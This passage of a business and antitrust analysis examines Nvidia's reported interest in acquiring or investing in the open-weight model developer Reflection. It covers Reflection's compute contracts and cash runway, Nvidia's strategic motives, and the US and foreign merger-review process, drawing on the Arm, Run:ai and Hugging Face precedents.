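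The exit clause also puts Reflection at risk, because SpaceX can use it too. If another customer offered more for the chips, Reflection could lose its main training cluster on three months' notice, possibly while training its next model. Anthropic, which pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, also has a contract with that notice period, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

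The second contract is with Nebius, a cloud provider based in Amsterdam. It is worth more than $1 billion and runs through 2029, and Nebius has confirmed it, according to The Next Web. None of the coverage mentions a right to end it early, so a cautious buyer would treat the full amount as committed until it had read the contract.

| Contract | Per month | Per year | Full term | Firm from the start |
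|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $150 million | $1.8 billion | $6.3 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| Nebius (if spread evenly) | About $24 million | About $0.3 billion | Over $1 billion | Unknown, perhaps all |
| Both | About $174 million | About $2.1 billion | Over $7.3 billion | $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion or more |

Reflection's planned data center in South Korea could add to this. The headline of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal story, linked from Reflection's news page, puts the startup's spending on it in the "billions". The agreement is only a memorandum, so Reflection can presumably still decide how much to spend.

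### How long the money would last

If both contracts run to term, they would cost at least $2.7 billion more than the $4.63 billion Reflection has raised in total. By the end of 2026, they will have cost about $1 billion. If Reflection had spent nothing else, the remaining $3.6 billion would cover both contracts until about September 2028.

That date is an upper limit because Reflection also has to pay its staff and data suppliers, and it already had a computing cluster to pay for in 2025. If these costs total $1 billion, the money runs out around March 2028. The costs could easily be higher, and a bigger model may need more chips than the current contracts provide.

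Revenue is unlikely to change this soon. Reflection has not published revenue figures, but FutureSearch forecasts annualized revenue of $35 million by the end of 2027, with a range of $1 million to $350 million. The central forecast would pay for about six days of computing per year, and the top of the range would pay for two months. Asimov, Reflection's earlier product, costs $15,000 to $25,000 per user a year, according to Sacra. Even at the higher price, Reflection would need about 84,000 users to cover the two contracts. Most customers start with 5 to 20 users.

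Reflection's bigger hope is its "AI factory", a package that would let an institution build its own AI system from Reflection's models and the institution's own data and computing power. Olson reports that hedge funds and trading firms are already eager to build such systems. But the executives and analysts Olson cites say that open-weight models still account for only a small proportion of businesses' AI use.

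Reflection therefore needs a large new source of money or chips, though it probably didn't need one yet in October 2026, because it had closed a $2.5 billion round only six months earlier. Startups usually raise money well before they run out, which suggests that Reflection will have to find more sometime in 2027. It could give notice to SpaceX and save $1.8 billion a year, but then it would have far fewer chips for training the larger models on which its valuation depends.

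This gives Reflection time to refuse a poor offer, but it also makes Nvidia's help valuable. Another $1 billion in cash would cover the two contracts for less than six months, and part of it would return to Nvidia through its chip customers. A reliable supply of chips would protect Reflection if it lost the SpaceX cluster at short notice. Raising the money elsewhere may be harder than in April, because new investors can now compare Beam with its rivals.

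### Who would inherit the contracts

If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, it would normally take over Reflection's contracts with SpaceX and Nebius, and would in effect be renting its own chips back from them. It could easily afford to, since $2.1 billion is about three days of its net income at its latest quarter's rate. The contracts might require the suppliers' consent to a change of owner, and SpaceX could end its contract regardless.

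In a license-and-hire deal, Reflection would keep the contracts but lose many of the people who use the chips. It could end the SpaceX contract by paying about $450 million in remaining rent. The Nebius contract might be harder to end, so Reflection's remaining shareholders would want a license fee large enough to cover it, or a promise from Nvidia to take over the capacity.

If Nvidia only bought more shares, Reflection would keep paying both bills itself. It would receive cash from the purchase only if Nvidia bought new shares from the company rather than existing ones from other investors.

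## Why a chip maker wants developers of open-weight models

Nvidia gives its own AI models away and makes its money from hardware, so Reflection could be useful to it without ever earning a profit. Free models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and their developers can help Nvidia design better chips. But Nvidia could get most of these benefits as an investor or supplier. The best reason to buy Reflection, or to hire its staff, is that Nvidia's own published models are weaker than Beam at long coding tasks.

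### Nvidia's own models

Nvidia has been developing AI models since 2023, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia confirms building AI models that compete with its own biggest customers*. Its main family of language models, Nemotron, includes the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Reflection compared with Beam. Its later models are much smaller. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. In October Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion parameters, and Super VL, which also handles images. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists other families of open models for robots, self-driving vehicles, biology and business data.

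On December 1, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 at a conference in Washington. The first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. Nvidia says it will generate tokens five times faster, but outsiders can't check that until Nvidia publishes the model. A larger model, Ultra, and a smaller one, Lightning, will follow, according to *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4* (Faisal, 2026).

Nvidia publishes datasets and training recipes along with its models' weights, whereas Reflection has kept Beam's dataset private. Nvidia also develops Nemotron with the Nemotron Coalition, a group of outside companies that contribute data and expertise. Reflection was one of the first members when Nvidia launched the coalition in March 2026, so the two companies were already working together on models before the reported talks.

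Nvidia reportedly plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* traces the figure to a financial filing and adds that Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to Wired. But in its report for the quarter ending October 26, 2025, Nvidia listed $26 billion of cloud-computing contracts for research and for its own cloud service, without mentioning open models. By July 26, 2026, the total was $29 billion, and Nvidia said the contracts were for research on open models, such as Nemotron, and on self-driving software.

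The $29 billion is therefore a commitment to rent computing power, only part of which will go to open models. It doesn't include salaries or acquisitions. Still, Nvidia expects to pay $8 billion of it in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, about four times the annual cost of Reflection's two computing contracts. Reflection's researchers would probably have far more computing power at Nvidia than they have now.

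The program also seems likely to outlast Jensen Huang, who resigned around November 12, a month after the FT reported the talks. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 two weeks later.

### What Reflection would add to Nemotron

Nvidia has concentrated on making its models fast, but speed alone does little for long tasks. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans $7 Billion Poolside Deal*, a secondhand account, reports that Nvidia claimed Nemotron 3.5 Lightning generated tokens about four times faster than models of similar size, but that its performance on agentic tasks improved by only about 30%. If that figure refers to speed, generating tokens took up less than a third of the time on those tasks, and the rest went to work such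 as running tools and waiting for results. A model that needs fewer steps would also save some of the time spent on tools and waiting.

Beam's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra on coding-agent tests suggests that Reflection could help Nvidia improve Nemotron's performance as a coding agent. The staff who trained Beam could run similar reinforcement learning for Nemotron, using Reflection's private collection of tasks and the software that generates them.

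How much Nvidia needs Reflection's team depends on how well Nemotron 4 performs, since Nvidia is also aiming those models at coding and other agentic work. Nvidia's managers presumably have early test results, which are not public. If the new models match Beam, Nvidia has much less reason to pay for the team. It may also be getting similar expertise from the coding startup Poolside. In August, Nvidia reportedly planned to license Poolside's technology and hire most of its engineers.

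A purchase would create some duplication. Reflection's next model and Nemotron 4 Super should both come out in early 2027, and both target coding agents. Nvidia would have to merge the two efforts or pay for both.

### Free models and chip sales

Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A company that sells one of them has a reason to make the other cheap. AI models and chips are complements because running a model requires chips.

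Suppose businesses use an AI model for a certain kind of job, and each job takes $3 of computing, half of which pays for Nvidia hardware. The developer of a closed model charges another $7 per job. A cloud company that runs an open model adds only $1, because it got the model for free. The job is worth more to some businesses than to others, so they buy more jobs at $4 than at $10.

| | Closed model | Open model |
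|---|---|---|
| Computing per job | $3 | $3 |
| Charge on top | $7 | $1 |
| Price per job | $10 | $4 |
| Jobs per year | 100 million | 300 million |
| Nvidia's hardware sales | $150 million | $450 million |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $112 million | $337 million |

The gross profit is based on Nvidia's latest gross margin, 74.8% (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). All the other numbers are invented. In this example, Nvidia could spend up to about $224 million a year on a free model and still make a profit.

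The advantage shrinks if the closed developer spends its income on chips, as the large AI companies do. If it spent half of its $7 on computing for training, and half of that went to Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would sell another $175 million in the closed case, for a total of $325 million, compared with $450 million with the open model.

Greater efficiency could reverse the result. If the open model in the example needed a third as much computing, roughly the saving Reflection claims for Beam, Nvidia would sell 50 cents of hardware per job, and businesses would have to buy 650 million jobs for its sales to reach $325 million. They might, since the price per job would fall to $2. Efficiency, Reflection's main selling point, is therefore good for Nvidia only if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it.

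Nvidia needs the demand because by July 2026 it had committed $279 billion to supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, and nearly all of the new total is due by January 2029. It promotes open models partly on the grounds that organizations can, in Briski's words, "deploy on infrastructure they control", which usually means buying or renting hardware. Nvidia also told investors in August that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialized models on Nemotron.

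The theory is sound, but the number of chips Nvidia sells because of open models is unknown. Blackwood notes that Nvidia doesn't separately report its revenue from training and from running models, let alone from running open ones.

Nvidia doesn't need to own Reflection to benefit in this way, because Beam is free whoever owns the company. Ownership would mainly protect Nvidia against a change of policy. Reflection has to justify a $25 billion valuation, so it might decide to keep its best models private and sell access to them. But Nvidia could reduce that risk for less money by making open publication a condition of new funding or chips.

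### Dependence on a few large buyers

Nvidia depends on a few companies for much of its revenue. Four direct customers accounted for 61% of it in the quarter to October 26, 2025, and in July 2026 five direct customers owed 70% of the money Nvidia was waiting to collect. Direct customers include manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers for others, so these figures don't show exactly who uses the chips.

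Some of the biggest users of Nvidia's chips are trying to rely on them less. Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips for years, and The Information reported in August on OpenAI's first, Jalapeño. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines is very unlikely to design a chip for it. If more AI use shifts to such companies, Nvidia will have more customers, each with less power to bargain or leave.

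Nvidia has said it wants a broader market. In its July filing, it listed $36 billion of commitments to rent capacity from AI cloud providers, which it described as a way to serve startups, businesses, research organizations and governments. These commitments shrink as other customers take up the capacity.

Nvidia has also found a way to keep OpenAI as a customer without owning it. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data-center campus in Ohio. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantee makes Nvidia more dependent on OpenAI's finances and so increases the value of other customers.

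Smaller customers would bring their own risks. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz argues that they have weaker finances than the largest technology companies, so Nvidia will probably have to lend them more. He cites a jump in the average time Nvidia waits for payment, from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. But this is poor evidence for his argument, because Kress attributed the jump to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade credit ratings, whose finances are strong.

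Reflection is too small a customer to matter on its own. Its computing contracts equal less than half a percent of Nvidia's sales at the latest quarter's rate, and much of that money goes to intermediary cloud companies. Its small size also counts against the idea that Nvidia wants its own AI developers to use chips it can't sell elsewhere, which Digital Citizen treats as speculation. Reflection could broaden Nvidia's market only if many other organizations ran its models. An investment would serve that purpose at least as well as a purchase, since organizations that want to control their own AI may prefer an independent supplier.

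### Keeping developers on Nvidia hardware

The Decoder describes Nvidia's spending on open models as partly a way to keep developers locked into its hardware. The format in which a model stores its numbers could contribute to this. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses about four bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, and its recent chips have circuits that calculate in NVFP4 directly. Other chips generally have to convert the numbers first, which loses some of the speed. Nvidia publishes a version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in this format.

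The format doesn't keep users on Nvidia's chips for long. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, has converted Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to a format that many kinds of computer can use. Its *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* includes instructions for Macs, which run on Apple's chips. Converted versions may be slower or less accurate, but anyone with the weights can make them. CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, probably does more than any model to keep them on those chips, because they would have to rewrite their own code to switch.

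Nvidia presents the same engineering as a benefit to users. According to Faisal, the company says Nemotron 4's new architecture will let each GPU serve more people. A model that runs especially well on Nvidia's chips can save its users money and also give them a reason to keep using those chips.

Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia hardware as an independent company, and Nvidia's engineers could help it tune the next model without an acquisition. Nvidia would need control of Reflection to stop it from supporting competitors' chips. Blocking that support would achieve little as long as the weights were public, because AMD or Google could adapt the model themselves, and it would give antitrust authorities an obvious reason to object.

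### Learning what future chips need

Designing a chip takes years, so Nvidia's engineers have to predict what models will require long before customers can tell them. A team that trains large models can show them which calculations take the most time and where memory or networking causes delays. Nvidia says in *Open Secret*, a blog post about its Nemotron models, that it discovered the NVFP4 format through its work on the models and that the format "is influencing the design of future NVIDIA systems."

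This is good evidence that it helps to have model builders in the company, but Nvidia already has them. In the same post, Nvidia also credits models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which it owns. It used Alibaba's Qwen to improve Nemotron's training data, and it created datasets for teaching models to reason in response to DeepSeek R1.

Reflection could still teach Nvidia something about large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses hardware differently from pretraining. For example, a delay in generating or scoring attempts can leave the chips that update the model idle. Reflection has published much of what it learned, and an investor or chip supplier could ask for more under a confidentiality agreement. Daily contact between the two engineering teams would probably teach Nvidia more, but that benefit alone seems unlikely to justify a price of $25 billion.

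### American models and Chinese ones

The FT's report that the Trump administration hopes Reflection will rival Chinese models fits the administration's published policy. In *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, the White House argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it wanted the leading ones to be American. The plan called for better access to computing power for startups and researchers but left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It did not single out Reflection or promise to fund any one company.

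The administration has gone a little further by agreeing to use Reflection's models, so the reported hope looks real. But there is no public sign that the government has asked Nvidia to act on it.

Evidence on how widely Americans use Chinese open models is patchy. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In a December 2025 study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, it reported that Chinese open models had handled about 13% of its traffic over the previous year and nearly 30% in some weeks. But OpenRouter's users are spread around the world, and developers who choose among many models are not typical of businesses. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of the startups using open models were using Chinese ones. Startups using open models are a small group, if Olson's sources are right that open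 models still account for little of businesses' AI use.

Both figures are about a year old or older, and neither measures American companies' overall use of Chinese models. A company that downloads a model and runs it privately leaves almost no public trace, so even a current survey could miss much of this use. The figures support the conclusion that Chinese models are popular with American developers, but not that most American businesses depend on them.

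Nvidia has its own reasons to share the administration's goal. Its sales to companies based in China fell from 23% of revenue in the quarter ending October 2024 to 5% a year later, as US export rules limited what it could sell there. Those rules also give Chinese developers a reason to design their models for Chinese chips. If those models became standard in other countries, Nvidia could lose sales there too. Supporting an American alternative could also earn Nvidia goodwill from the officials who decide on export licenses, although there is no evidence of such a bargain.

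In July 2026, Nvidia led more than 40 companies in launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for cybersecurity. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* that the group also opposed calls to restrict access to open models. Nvidia presented its December models as a way to advance "U.S. technology leadership".

Reflection would count as American whether or not Nvidia owned it. An independent Reflection might even suit the government better, because a purchase would put its models and Nvidia's Nemotron under one owner, leaving one fewer competitor in the market. But if Reflection were about to run out of money, a purchase would be better for the policy than a closure.

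### The case against buying a model developer

Nvidia would be competing with some of its best customers. Asianet Newsable notes that the company's spending on models could bring it into more direct competition with OpenAI and Google in the business market. Those companies might respond by moving to their own chips sooner or by telling Nvidia less about their plans. Losing that information could hurt Nvidia, because the largest AI developers know more than Reflection does about what future models will need.

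Nvidia's answer is that its models serve a different purpose. Asianet Newsable describes them as tools that help businesses build applications for Nvidia's chips, unlike consumer chatbots. This is only partly convincing, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses too. Some large companies seem willing to cooperate. Microsoft contributed to a method for assessing model risk that Nvidia announced in December, and joined the Open Secure AI Alliance along with IBM and Dell. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, but they may have had other reasons, such as their preference for closed models.

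There is no sign yet that competition has reduced Nvidia's sales. Its revenue rose 20% between the second and third quarters, months after news of its $26 billion plan, and Kress raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%. But customers order chips long in advance and have few good alternatives, so any damage would take years to appear. Buying Reflection would also be a stronger signal than expanding Nemotron.

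A purchase could weaken Reflection as well. Its founders left Google DeepMind to start an independent company, and some employees may have joined because it was independent. They might leave rather than work for a large corporation, particularly one without a permanent chief executive. Reflection also promises customers control over their own AI, and they would find that harder to believe from a subsidiary of the dominant chip supplier. Nvidia has not publicly addressed either problem in connection with Reflection. It could offer staff generous pay and far more chips to keep them, and continue publishing the weights to reassure customers.

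The most basic objection is that open models already run mostly on Nvidia's chips. Reflection trained Beam on them and would probably train its next model on them without a new deal. Nvidia might therefore pay $25 billion for demand it would get anyway.

However, the extra demand would not have to be large. Spread over five years, the price is $5 billion a year, and Reflection's computing contracts add $2.1 billion a year. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would need about $9.5 billion a year in additional sales to cover both, or 2% of its revenue at the latest quarter's rate. This estimate leaves out salaries, taxes and any value Reflection still had after five years. But only sales that Nvidia would not have made if Reflection had stayed independent count toward the 2%, and Nvidia already gets many of the benefits from its existing stake.

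## Buying the company outright: the merger review

At $25 billion, Reflection would be Nvidia's largest completed purchase, and US law would make Nvidia wait while antitrust officials reviewed the deal. The wait could last two months if they saw no problem, or about a year and a half if the case went to court.

### The US review, step by step

The two companies would sign an agreement that sets the price, how Reflection operates until the sale closes, and who pays if regulators block the sale. Both would then send a premerger notification to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, as the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires for large acquisitions.

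Whether companies must notify regulators depends mainly on the price, so Reflection's low revenue would not exempt a purchase. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year in line with gross national product, according to its *New HSR thresholds and filing fees for 2026* (2026). The minimum for 2026 is $133.9 million. Above $535.5 million, companies must notify whatever their sales or assets, unless an exemption applies, according to the law firm Lewis Rice.

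The filing fee for a deal of this size is $2.46 million, about a hundredth of one percent of the price. This is the top rate in Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the fee depends on the filing date, while the threshold that applies depends on the closing date. New figures normally take effect each February, but no plausible change would exempt a $25 billion purchase.

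In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer merger notification form, which among other things asks companies to describe any supply relationship between them. A federal court struck it down, and an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the appeal. The older form has applied again since March 19, 2026, though companies may still use the longer one, according to Bromley, English and Todaro (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FTC aimed to publish any proposal for a replacement by the end of the year. A proposal would still need public comment, so a filing in early 2027 would probably use the older form. Officials would ask about Nvidia's chip supply whichever form the company used.

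The filing starts a waiting period, normally 30 days (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). Either agency can take the case, but the Justice Department probably would, because it is already investigating Nvidia. If the reviewing agency takes no action, the companies can close the deal when the period ends. If it needs a little more time, Nvidia can withdraw the filing and resubmit it within two business days, which restarts the 30 days without a second fee.

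If officials have serious doubts, they issue a second request, a demand for internal documents and data. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied, which usually takes months. They often sign a timing agreement promising to wait even longer.

The Justice Department tried to speed up this stage in 2026. In July it published a new model timing agreement to focus investigations on the key issues early, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. It also introduced a "targeted" second request, which lawyers at Paul Weiss consider a sign of a friendlier attitude to business (Law360, *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*). A targeted request would best suit a deal with one or two well-defined problems, but a Reflection deal raises several, which overlap with an open investigation.

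The review ends in clearance, a settlement or a lawsuit, unless the companies abandon the deal first. In a settlement, the buyer accepts conditions, such as a duty to keep supplying competitors. To block the deal, the government would have to convince a federal judge that the purchase violates Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC also has an in-house judge, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

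The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* notes that the agencies can challenge a merger even after it has cleared review and closed, although they rarely do.

### Reviews abroad

Most other authorities decide whether to review a merger based on the companies' local revenue, and Reflection almost certainly has too little. But several can now also review purchases of expensive startups with almost no sales.

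| Authority | Usual revenue test | How it could still review Reflection | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | At least two of the companies each have over €250 million in EU revenue (€100 million under an alternative test) | A member state with power over the deal refers it to the European Commission | 25 working days, plus 90 to 125 for an in-depth investigation |
| United Kingdom | The target has over £100 million in UK revenue | One company supplies at least a third of a product in the UK and has over £350 million in UK revenue, and the other has some link to the UK | 40 working days, plus 24 to 32 weeks |
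| China | At least two of the companies each have over 800 million yuan in Chinese revenue | The regulator orders a filing because the deal may restrict competition in China | Up to 180 days, excluding pauses |

A referral to the European Commission is a real possibility. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that the Commission can't accept a merger referral from a country that has no power to review the merger itself. But Italy, Denmark and some other countries can call in mergers below their normal thresholds, and Germany and Austria have tests based on the purchase price. The German test applies above €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. It is debatable whether downloads of a free model would count.

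The UK could probably claim jurisdiction too, because Nvidia's share of AI chips is large enough and Reflection would need only some business there. China has the weakest grounds, since Reflection presents itself as an alternative to Chinese models, but its response is the hardest to predict. In September 2025, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a network-equipment maker. China had approved that purchase with conditions in 2020.

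### A fast and a slow timetable

These estimates for a $25 billion purchase combine the legal deadlines with the usual length of the other steps.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| US filing | Week 2 | Month 1 |
| End of the first waiting period | Week 7 | Month 3, after one withdrawal and refiling |
| Second request | None | Month 3 |
| Both companies have complied | – | Month 8 |
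| Justice Department decides | – | Month 11 |
| Court ruling, if it sues | – | Month 17 |
| Foreign reviews | None | Months 4 to 15 |
| Closing | Month 2 | Months 11 to 18, if at all |

If the companies signed in January 2027, the fast case would end in March 2027 and the slow one in mid-2028. The fast case is unlikely, because Nvidia allowed four to ten months for its Hugging Face deal, which costs about half as much. Reflection would probably take six months to a year.

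### Arm and Run:ai

Nvidia's worst experience with merger reviews was its attempt to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to pay $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm's designs and shared confidential plans with Arm, so Nvidia could withhold the designs or use the plans. British and EU authorities had also opened in-depth investigations. Nvidia gave up in February 2022, and Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

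Run:ai was a much easier case. Nvidia agreed in April 2024 to buy the Israeli startup, whose software divides work among GPUs, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai had too little revenue for an automatic EU review, but Italy called the deal in for review and referred it to the European Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral in court, and the status of that challenge matters to any plan to buy Reflection. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, partly because customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai, and Nvidia closed it that month.

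Customers have plenty of alternatives to Reflection's product, as they did to Run:ai's. No rival chip maker depends on Beam the way Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm's designs. But Reflection's competitors depend on Nvidia's chips, and a review would center on that dependence.

The Run:ai purchase also shows that regulators may still investigate a deal after it is approved. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, cites a Reuters report that the Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia covers both Run:ai and SchedMD. Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers, in 2025.

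### Hugging Face

The closest precedent, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, is still under review. Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026, that the price was about $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that is for shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares is for employees who stay, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. If Nvidia set aside the same proportion of $25 billion for Reflection's employees, they would get about $1.9 billion, or more than $8 million each.

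Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes that Nvidia was paying mainly for the platform's position at the center of open-source AI. The platform hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

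When Nvidia announced the purchase of Hugging Face, it promised that the platform would carry models from every developer and support other companies' clouds and chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. These promises of neutrality answer the obvious antitrust objections, but competitors would find them hard to enforce because Nvidia made them in a blog post. They would be much stronger as part of a settlement that a court could enforce. Jensen Huang, who wrote the post, has since left, and Nvidia says he resigned both as chief executive and from the board. A company's commitments don't lapse when its chief executive leaves, but informal ones depend more on who is in charge.

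On October 28 Reuters reported that the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals. Reuters had two sources, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

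方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that there was no public second request or lawsuit by October 29. 方 infers that officials were still only asking questions, which is plausible but not certain, because the government doesn't announce second requests. If Nvidia filed in mid-September, the first 30 days ended around October 19, before the Reuters story. Either Nvidia had refiled or filed late, or the Justice Department had already issued a second request privately.

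### Chip supply to rival labs

Antitrust lawyers call it foreclosure when a supplier that owns a company refuses to supply that company's rivals or gives them worse terms. To show that foreclosure is likely, an authority normally has to establish that the supplier could do it, would profit from it, and would harm competition by doing it.

Nvidia is clearly able to hurt some AI developers. Google and Amazon have their own chips, and 鲍 notes that AMD has multibillion-dollar agreements with several AI labs and cloud companies. But a smaller developer such as Thinking Machines Lab or Mistral would find it slow and expensive to switch chips mid-project. Nvidia could hurt such a developer without refusing its orders, by delivering its newest chips to Reflection a few months earlier.

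Whether Nvidia would profit from refusing to sell chips to Reflection's competitors depends on how scarce the chips are. If it refused to sell $1 billion of chips to a competitor and nobody else wanted them, it would lose about $748 million in gross profit at its latest margin. That is more than twice FutureSearch's most optimistic forecast of Reflection's annual revenue, so the refusal would make no financial sense. But if other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell them the same chips at the same price and lose no profit.

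Some evidence suggests that chips are scarce enough for this to matter. Officials are reportedly examining whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such an offer would attract customers only if they couldn't get all the chips they wanted. The allegation has not led to a case, and it concerns hardware rather than AI models. If true, it would show that Nvidia has used its control of scarce chips to help sell its other products.

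Nvidia could reply that it has little to gain from Reflection's sales, since Reflection gives its main product away, and much to lose if customers stop trusting Nvidia. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so cutting their chip supply would hurt its own investments. These are good arguments about the largest labs but weaker ones about small developers of open models, which compete with Reflection most directly and buy too few chips to retaliate.

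Giving Reflection extra chips would not in itself be illegal. Reflection uses so few of Nvidia's chips that Nvidia could triple the startup's capacity without taking much from anyone else. More computing power might increase competition by helping Reflection catch up with the Chinese developers. The government would need evidence that Nvidia was likely to deprive others of chips.

A settlement could require Nvidia to supply other labs on equal terms. American judges have given weight to similar offers to keep supplying competitors. AT&T made one before the Justice Department failed to stop it from buying Time Warner in 2018, and Microsoft made one before the FTC failed to stop it from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard in 2023. Equal treatment would be harder to check for chips than for television channels or games, because price, delivery date, networking and engineering help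 all affect what a customer gets.

### Models that run badly on other chips

Nvidia could also use Reflection against competing chip makers such as AMD. It could design Reflection's next model around features that only Nvidia chips have, or refuse to help competitors prepare their software before the model's release. This would harm competition only if customers wanted Reflection's models enough to choose their chips based on them, and if nobody else could get the models to run well on competitors' chips.

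Neither condition holds for Beam. It has better open rivals, and other chip makers can adapt its published weights. A refusal to cooperate might leave AMD's customers waiting days or weeks for a version that runs well.

If Nvidia kept a future model's weights private and offered the model only on its own hardware, competitors couldn't adapt it. Customers could still use another model, so the harm would be serious only if Reflection moved well ahead of other developers. Reviewers have to consider the future, so they would want to see early results from the larger model Reflection is training. Nvidia could address the concern by promising to keep publishing the weights, with documentation that lets other chip makers support them.

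### Access to rivals' plans

AI labs tell Nvidia a lot about their business. An order shows how much computing power a lab expects to have and when, and a request for engineering help may show how its next model works. If Nvidia passed this on to Reflection, Reflection could copy the work or time its releases to draw attention away from a competitor's. Labs might respond by telling Nvidia less, which would make its chips less useful to them.

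Nvidia's knowledge of its customers' plans would give Reflection an advantage over other labs only if the information reached Reflection's researchers, it was specific enough to use, and the labs had no practical way to withhold it. The FTC made a similar argument against the Arm purchase, but no public evidence shows that Nvidia has misused customers' plans to help its models.

Nvidia's best reply is that it already develops Nemotron, so the conflict of interest exists without Reflection. Merger reviewers assess what the deal would change. Buying Reflection would add a team that is better at coding agents, and so better able to exploit what it learned about customers' plans, but this would only worsen an existing conflict. The usual remedy is an information barrier, which forbids chip-sales staff from sharing those plans with the model developers. Companies can set one up quickly, but outsiders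 can't easily tell whether employees follow it.

### The number of competing open models

Nvidia and Reflection are also direct competitors, because both publish large models for coding agents. How much competition a merger would remove depends on which other models customers would accept as substitutes. The table counts the developers of the large open-weight models that Reflection compared with Beam, plus Meta, Mistral and Amazon.

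| Models that customers will consider | Developers now | After a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| All large open-weight models | 10: Reflection, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | 9 |
| Those from outside China | 6 | 5 |
| American ones only | 5 | 4 |

A merger that reduced the number of developers from ten to nine would rarely worry an antitrust authority, particularly when the company for sale ranks near the bottom on quality, but a reduction from five to four could. The government could argue for counting only non-Chinese developers because some Western customers avoid Chinese models. It would have to show that these customers would not turn to closed models instead, and many already use them.

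Nvidia would have a reasonable defense even in the narrowest case, because Meta and Amazon are richer than almost any startup and have published large models since October. The models are also free, so the purchase could hardly raise their price. The likelier harm is that Nvidia would merge two research programs and publish fewer or less varied models.

### Owning Hugging Face as well

Nvidia could more easily favor Reflection if it also owned the main site where developers find open models. It could place Reflection's models at the top of search results or make them easier to deploy than others. It might also see which companies download or adapt a competitor's model, often before that competitor knows who its users are.

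Control over chips and control over model distribution could reinforce each other. A small lab that complained about its chip supply would also have to worry about its models' visibility on Hugging Face. The platform's promise to carry every developer's models would stop Nvidia from removing a competitor's models, but it doesn't cover rankings, recommendations or user data.

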